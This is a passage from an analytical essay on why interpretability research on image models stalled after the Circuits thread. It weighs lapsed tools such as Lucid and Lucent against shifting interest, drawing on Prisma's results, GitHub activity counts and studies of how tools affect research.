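|---|---|---|
| Web of Science counts | Academic authors in all fields | Blogs and forums; any split by kind of model |
| List of milestones, 2020–2023 | Mechanistic interpretability | Most explainable AI for vision |
| CVPR workshops, 2025 and 2026 | Computer-vision researchers | Work at other conferences and in companies |
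| General interpretability workshops | Machine-learning and safety researchers | Most vision specialists |
| *Modelpedia* | Authors at ICLR 2025 | Change over time |

Safety researchers mostly followed the people who had made Lucid and the Circuits thread, who published on blogs, in *Distill*, and later on their own website. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the early field as having developed separately from other interpretability work. To safety researchers, vision research seemed to stop in 2021 because the people they read had changed subject.

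Computer-vision researchers had their own meetings on interpretability. In June 2026, CVPR (2026) hosted the fifth edition of a workshop on explainable AI for computer vision, so the series ran through much of the supposed stall. A similar workshop at ICCV (2025), another large vision conference, included VITAL, a new feature visualization method. A broader review, *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), found 55 studies on explaining multimodal models, with a surge in the last two years. Most of the studies came from institutions in China, which had no part in the Circuits work.

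Few of these researchers would have seen the end of the Circuits thread as a turning point, because it had never been central to their field. Many of them also wanted explanations for different purposes, such as understanding one medical diagnosis or finding bias in a face-recognition system. They kept working, so interest in explaining image models survived, but their work did not replace the attempt to describe a whole network from its weights.

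The two communities have recently begun to share methods. Most of the fourteen papers listed in CVF's *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2026) cover familiar subjects such as heat maps and concepts, but two use transcoders, which researchers first developed to find circuits in language models.

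## Did missing tools cause the stall, or follow from it?

Lucid broke too late to have started the stall. Its notebooks stopped working in August 2022, 16 months after the last Circuits article and 20 months after Olah left OpenAI. But research on image models also needed tools for newer networks and methods, and for several years few people built them. That shortage probably slowed the recovery, although nobody can say by how much.

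### The case for tools as a cause

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) argue most directly that missing tools contributed to the stall, and they built a toolkit, Prisma, to help address it. In *Prisma*, they write that interpretability research on vision has lagged behind language "partially due to limited access to tools", trained networks and standard code. Language researchers had TransformerLens, a library by Nanda and Joseph Bloom for recording and changing what happens inside a language model. They also had software for training sparse autoencoders and public collections of trained ones. Joseph and colleagues knew of no other open toolkit specifically for vision interpretability.

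Nanda had allowed for the same possibility earlier, suggesting to newcomers that if the existing software for image models proved insufficient, they could, with some work, extend the design of TransformerLens to those models, especially vision transformers. Prisma is roughly that extension. But Nanda did not call software the main obstacle, and guessed that an extra researcher would usually do more good on language models.

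Prisma uses hooks, which are short functions that can save or replace the numbers at any named point in the network. Researchers also use hooks on small language models. In an early demonstration, Joseph replaced part of one attention head's output, and the network's prediction changed from tabby cat to Border collie.

The library loads more than 75 image and video models and uses the same naming scheme as TransformerLens, so a language-model researcher can switch without learning a new system. It includes more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders, covering every layer of one version of CLIP and one of DINO, an image model trained without labels. Each CLIP autoencoder rewrites a list of 768 numbers using a dictionary of 49,152 entries. Anyone can download the autoencoders instead of paying to train their own. The library also has toy vision transformers with one to four layers for people with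 very little computing power.

Joseph and colleagues tried the toolkit on CLIP and noticed two odd things. The first was that many more dictionary entries were active at once than in a language model. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, good autoencoders describe each token with 12 to 74 active entries. In CLIP, an autoencoder of similar accuracy needed about 500 or more for each image patch. This is awkward because the method is meant to give a person a short list to read.

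Part of the difference may come from how the two models divide their input. This version of CLIP cuts an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens:

| | Pieces per input | Active entries per piece | Active entries per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | about 50 | about 500 | about 25,000 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1,024 | 12 to 74 | about 12,000 to 76,000 |

By this count the models are comparable, but a researcher who wants to understand one patch still has to read 500 entries. Joseph and colleagues also suggest that images may hold more information per piece, and that training recipes borrowed from language may work poorly on images.

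The figure of 500 also depends on how heavily the training penalises active entries. In most layers, the autoencoders for image patches used between 760 and 1,010 entries and captured 99% of the variation in the activations. In one layer, with a much stronger penalty, the autoencoder used 89 and captured 72%. So 500 is one point on a trade-off rather than a fixed property of CLIP. Autoencoders limited to 64 or 128 active entries still had entries with several meanings. An autoencoder for the image generator Kandinsky used 122,631 entries for a single summary token, and people still managed to steer the generator's pictures with it.

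The other oddity concerned accuracy. To test an autoencoder, researchers replace a layer's real activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy and let the rest of the network continue. The network's loss, a measure of its error, should rise a little. They express the result as a share of the damage avoided:

recovered = (L_zero − L_copy) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the normal loss, L_copy is the loss with the copy, and L_zero is the loss when they set the activations to zero. A perfect copy gives 100%. In some layers the result was higher, which means that the network did better with the copy than with its own activations:

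| Network and layer | L_original | L_copy | L_zero | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, summary token, layer 7 | 6.7622 | 6.7621 | 6.9082 | 100.03% |
| CLIP, summary token, layer 11 (the last) | 6.7622 | 6.7578 | 6.9086 | 102.97% |
| DINO, layer 1 | 1.8851 | 1.9983 | 7.2154 | 97.88% |
| DINO, layer 7 | 1.8854 | 1.8694 | 7.1694 | 100.30% |

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder removes noise, but say the mechanism is unclear. The improvements are tiny, have no reported margins of error, and did not appear with the CLIP transcoders.

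Neither result settles much about vision models, but both suggest that there were basic things to discover once someone had the tools, as we would expect if a lack of tools had been holding researchers back. Those tools did not have to be Prisma's, because, as Joseph and colleagues acknowledge, another researcher had already reported in 2024 a drop in loss in CLIP's final layer.

### Would a working Lucid have been enough?

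Joseph and colleagues wanted to study vision transformers with sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. Lucid was a library for making pictures from convolutional networks, so its loss accounts for little of the tool shortage they describe.

If someone had maintained Lucid, beginners could have kept reproducing the Circuits articles easily, and research on InceptionV1 would have been simpler. Researchers studying vision transformers would have gained less. Fel and colleagues found that Lucid's method of generating images fails on those models. Lucid's five parts were all for making or displaying images, whereas researchers studying a transformer also want to see which patches each head attends to and what happens when a head's output changes.

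Lucid also depended on TensorFlow, while many researchers had moved to PyTorch. A user had asked for PyTorch support by about the start of 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / tensorflow/lucid issues and pull requests*. In early 2021 Goh was still submitting code to add CLIP to Lucid's collection of models. An active team might have added PyTorch support and then the rest, but that would have been new development rather than maintenance, and it would have required people who wanted to study vision transformers in this way.

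Feature visualization never lacked software for long. Lucent supported it, and so did OmniXAI, Salesforce's general library for explaining AI models. Salesforce's *Feature visualization (PyTorch)* shows that users could choose a layer, channel, neuron or direction as the objective, much as they could in Lucid.

The shortage was more serious for methods that came from language research. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, from 2023, describes the existing tools as needing considerable changes before they could be used on models that combine images and text. The researchers adapted the tools for BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, and found that its later layers had an important causal role. So the lack of a ready-made tool slowed their work but did not prevent it.

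Some gaps are not about software at all. According to Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers have done little work on models that combine images and text because they lack good ways to corrupt an image. Many causal tests need a corrupted input. A researcher runs the model on a normal input and then on a corrupted copy, repeats the corrupted run with one component's values copied in from the normal run, and measures how much of the original answer returns:

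restored = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_normal − p_corrupted)

Suppose a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a banana and 0.1 for a corrupted copy. If copying one attention head's values from the original run into the corrupted run raises the probability to 0.5, that restores half of the lost probability.

A researcher can change one word in a sentence and leave the rest alone, but it is harder to change only one feature of a picture. Covering a banana with noise removes its colour, but also its shape and texture, and produces an image unlike anything in the training data. If copying an attention head's original values back in restores the model's answer, the head might be compensating for any of these changes. Prisma's hooks can copy values from one run to another, but the researcher still has to choose the corrupted picture.

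Rudman's remedy is a corruption scheme called NOTICE. Rudman is also working on a dataset of altered photographs, such as one of a purple banana, in which only the colour, size or texture of an object changes. Researchers can use these photographs to look for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers from the picture or from what it learned about bananas in training.

Joseph and colleagues blame missing software and offer a library, while Rudman blames missing corruption methods and offers one. Both may be partly right, but people tend to notice the obstacle they have been working on, and neither source tests whether its obstacle was what kept researchers away.

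### Four explanations

There are at least four ways to connect the lapse of the tools with the stall, and we would expect to see different things under each:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The tools lapsed first | Research falls after the software breaks and recovers once somebody provides a working version |
| Interest left first | People change subject while the software still works, and working replacements attract few users |
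| The same few people built, used and maintained everything | Releases and articles stop at about the same time, when those people leave, and nobody reviews outsiders' repairs |
| Lost interest and lost tools fed each other | Research declines first, the broken software then makes it harder to return, and later interest and new tools grow together |

These explanations overlap. For example, a small team can leave because its interests have changed, and the software it abandons can then discourage others.

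### Activity before and after the breakdown

The rate at which people reported problems and proposed changes to Lucid gives a rough test. GitHub numbers both kinds of item in one sequence, so a few dated items show how quickly new ones arrived. The repository dates from 25 January 2018. GitHub's *Issues* page for Lucid dates item 277 to 14 January 2021, item 286 to 3 June 2021 and item 308, the last, to 9 November 2023.

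| Period | New items | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to 14 January 2021 | 277 | 7.8 |
| 14 January to 3 June 2021 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 3 June 2021 to 9 November 2023 | 22 | 0.8 |

Activity had fallen by about three-quarters in the first months of 2021, when the notebooks still worked with one extra line of code. Judging by the ages that Ecosyste.ms lists, people had opened about 300 of the 308 items before Google removed TensorFlow 1 from Colab. If broken notebooks had driven people away, we would expect activity to have fallen after the removal.

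The slowdown may have begun before Olah left. Item 234 is a warning about a change to Colab due on 27 March 2020. If it was posted shortly before that date, new items arrived at about nine a month until then and only four or five a month for the rest of the year.

These counts are a crude measure of interest. They include the developers' own changes and some automatic ones, and a bot opened the last item. A nearly finished library also needs fewer changes. Most importantly, the counts leave out newcomers who saw an error message and left. They can show that Lucid's active community shrank before the software broke, but not how many people later gave up because the notebooks were broken.

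Lucid's troubles arguably began in March 2020, when Google made TensorFlow 2 the default in Colab. Users soon reported missing modules and broken notebooks, which could support the tools-first explanation. But the change did not stop the Circuits group, which was doing most of the research and published eight more articles after that date.

### The same problem with and without a team

Google changed Colab twice. After the 2020 change, one contributor proposed updates to a series of notebooks, somebody dealt with and closed each one, and the library stayed usable.

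After the change in 2022, however, Lucid was not repaired. In late 2022 or early 2023, a user submitted changes that would move it to TensorFlow 2 and make it work on Colab again. The proposal drew three comments and was still open in mid-2024. In the summer of 2023, another user opened an issue titled "Lucid library maintenance", and nobody replied. Google archived the repository on 10 April 2024, after which nobody could accept the proposed changes.

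The comparison is imperfect because the later problem was harder to fix. One extra line of code was no longer enough, and the proposed repair may have had its own faults. But Lucid had a volunteer and a candidate repair, and lacked someone with the authority and time to review it. This is good evidence that the team's departure caused the tools to lapse.

It also fits what we know about who did the work. In a sample of 47 proposed changes to the code, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / tensorflow / lucid issue stats* attributes eight to Goh, Olah, Petrov and Schubert, who all co-wrote *Zoom In*. One outside contributor also submitted eight, so the group did not do everything. But the page lists only two maintainers, Olah and one other person, and neither as active.

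The timing also supports this explanation. Lucid, Microscope and the Circuits thread all stopped within five weeks of each other, a few months after Olah left. If the software had failed first, we would expect a gap between the failure and the last article. We would not particularly expect three projects to end together if interest had declined gradually across the field.

However, the departure of a small team does not explain why nobody replaced it, since Olah's group had published its methods, code and a long list of unanswered questions. The interest-first explanation accounts for this better. The group's stated reasons for turning to language models concerned the importance of those models, not the state of its software, and many potential successors found the same reasons convincing. Nanda, who greatly admired the Circuits work, said that very few people had ever worked on it and that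 most of the field now concentrated on language models.

### Did a working replacement bring people back?

Lucent, the PyTorch version of Lucid, is the most direct test of whether missing tools caused the stall, because it was available more than two years before Lucid's notebooks broke. If broken software had been the main obstacle, Lucent should have removed it, since it was free and worked.

Gorton's 2024 study of InceptionV1 used Lucent, and a research dataset hosted by G-Node, a service for neuroscientists, includes a copy of the library. Lucent had 623 stars on GitHub in 2025, about an eighth as many as Lucid. Nanda recommended Lucent to newcomers and told them not to bother learning Lucid. Newcomers to image models therefore had a tool, a list of problems and encouragement from a well-known researcher, but only a handful of people tried to explain more of InceptionV1.

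This is fairly strong evidence that broken software was not the main cause, but Lucent was not a perfect substitute. Its copy of InceptionV1 contained errors that Gorton had to correct and that a beginner would probably have missed.

Lucent then developed the same problem as Lucid. On GitHub, the developer of a modified copy writes that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer works with Colab's standard libraries. The likely cause is newer versions of PyTorch and of Kornia, an image-processing library. The developer hoped to repair Lucent and make it simple enough to use with students. The notice is undated, and Lucent's code was updated in March 2025, but 21 issues were open at the time.

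Lucent was mainly the work of Lim Swee Kiat, who adapted Lucid to PyTorch, and Lieberum, who wrote the documentation and developed the library further. Lucent's decline suggests that Lucid's fate had little to do with TensorFlow in particular. Research software breaks when the libraries it depends on change, and it stays broken if too few people care enough to repair it.

Missing tools may be both a cause and a result of the stall. When few people are interested in a library, it loses its maintainers and breaks, which makes work harder for the next person who becomes interested. An experienced researcher such as Gorton can repair the tool and carry on, but a student with a free weekend may choose a project on language models, where the software works. We have no count of such students, so this step is plausible but untested.

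### Did interest return before Prisma?

If a lack of tools had been the main obstacle, research should have picked up after Prisma appeared. Prisma's developers included a similar test in their project plan. They would consider their efforts to be working if they saw a "renaissance" in the field, with a cascade of related papers, posts and software.

Research on the internal workings of image models began to pick up in late 2023, before Joseph and Nanda announced Prisma in March 2024. By the time of that announcement, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt had broken CLIP's image representations into parts, and other researchers had adapted a tool for language models to BLIP. Joseph and colleagues write that vision research had recently been "gaining traction", and most of the studies they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024.

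The order is less clear than these dates suggest, because software can circulate before anyone announces it. The library's own repository, *ViT Prisma* (Joseph, 2023), is dated 2023, so Prisma and the revival started at about the same time. Growing interest probably led to the library, because Joseph wanted to study vision transformers and had to build the tools to do it.

Prisma may still have strengthened the revival. In *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025), a Prisma contributor describes using the tool to study what happens to a model's features during an adversarial attack, and calls it useful. A contributor's praise is weak evidence, but it does show that someone used the tool for a separate research question. But the vision workshop at CVPR published no more papers in 2026 than in 2025, which doesn't suggest a cascade of new research. Better evidence would be a count of studies by outsiders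 who used Prisma's trained autoencoders and could not have afforded to train their own.

People have continued to build new tools for the models they want to study. In July 2026, *Spectra* (Neo, Zheng et al., 2026) presented a library for models that combine vision and language, including recent Qwen models. The history of language interpretability is similar. Anthropic's researchers built Garçon in 2021 because they already wanted to examine large language models, and TransformerLens became publicly available the following year. In both fields, a few interested people built the first tools, which then made it easier for others to join.

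### How to argue for an effect of tools

Stories about a single library cannot show how much tools matter in general, but a broader literature addresses this. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that tools have had a disproportionate effect on which ideas in AI succeed. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

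Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to the huge numbers of simple multiplications that neural networks require. Researchers made progress when they started using graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

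Software can have a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students normally learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but make neural networks cumbersome to write. Hooker argues that this helped the rival rule-based approach stay popular.

The available tools may have influenced which image models researchers chose to study. Vision transformers closely resemble language models, so Prisma's developers could copy the structure of TransformerLens. InceptionV1 has no attention heads or residual stream, and it benefited much less from the boom in language research. A researcher choosing an image model in 2024 therefore had a practical reason to choose a transformer, whether or not it was the better subject. This could partly explain why research on image models revived without much of it returning to InceptionV1.

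Hooker's argument fits the end of the Circuits thread less well. In Hooker's examples, people could not test an idea properly because they lacked the equipment, whereas Olah's group had the equipment, had used it successfully and changed subject anyway. Hooker also admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded with different hardware. Historical examples like these can make it plausible that tools affected research, but they don't show how large the effect was.

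### How to measure one

Good tools may help a field produce more papers, but popular fields also tend to attract good tools, so the effect of the tools is hard to measure. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, found a way to separate these two possibilities in biology.

They studied biological resource centres, which store living materials such as cells and bacteria and supply them to any scientist. These centres do for cells roughly what a well-maintained public code library does for software. They also check that samples are correctly labelled, which matters because scientists discovered in the 1970s that a single vigorous strain had contaminated dozens of cell lines. The small errors in Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 were a minor version of the same problem.

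Furman and Stern looked for materials that had moved into a large American centre for reasons unrelated to their popularity. They found three collections. Two moved in the early 1980s because the institutions that held them were short of money, and the third moved from 1994 because the scientist in charge changed jobs. The three collections were connected with 108 research articles, and Furman and Stern matched each one with a similar article from the same journal. They then compared how often other scientists cited the two groups before and after the move. In simplified form, the calculation is:

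effect = (moved, after / moved, before) / (matched, after / matched, before)

Suppose citations to articles in the first group fall from 10 a year to 9 as the articles age, while citations to the matched articles fall from 5 to 2.5. The ratios are 0.9 and 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives an effect of 1.8, or 80% more citations than we would otherwise expect. The first group's higher starting count doesn't affect the result, because the method compares each group with its own past.

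In one version of the analysis in the June 2010 draft, articles whose materials later moved to the centre already had 112% more citations than the matched articles. Access to the centre then added more than 70%. Across all versions, access increased citations by 57% to 135%. A comparison that didn't separate the existing difference from the effect of access would have greatly exaggerated what the centre did.

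Furman and Stern also checked for other explanations. Citations were not clearly rising before the move, so the centre had not simply acquired materials that were about to become popular. Related articles by the same scientists gained citations too, which makes it unlikely that researchers had switched from one article to another. The effect grew from about 40% soon after the move to more than 125% ten years later.

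The study is much better evidence than the history of Lucid, and it supports the general belief that access to materials helps research. Its findings may not apply fully to software. Anyone can copy Lucid's code from a web page, unlike a cell line, so losing the official version should do less harm. The study also measured the effect of improving access, not of losing it.

Preserved material can also prove useful long after interest in it has faded. Scientists found the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* in a hot spring in the late 1960s and deposited it with the same centre, with no practical use in mind. More than 15 years later it became essential to the standard method for copying DNA. On a much smaller scale, InceptionV1 has become useful again as a test case for new methods. This was possible because its weights and the descriptions of its neurons had survived.

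### What one case cannot show

A study of research software could copy this design. Google removed TensorFlow 1 from Colab for reasons unrelated to interest in any particular library, and the change affected many research projects at once. A researcher could compare how often other people built on projects with a working PyTorch version and on projects without one, before and after the removal in August 2022.

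Lucid would add little to a study of whether losing tools stalls research, because the work that depended on it had mostly stopped before the software broke. Language models were also drawing researchers away throughout the period, and one library is not enough to separate their effect from that of the broken notebooks.

Olah's group left this line of research while its good tools still worked, which counts against the belief that good tools are enough to keep research going. The case does not show that tools make no difference, because we can count the people who reported errors, copied the code or published a paper, but not those who would have studied InceptionV1 in 2023 if the tutorial had still run.
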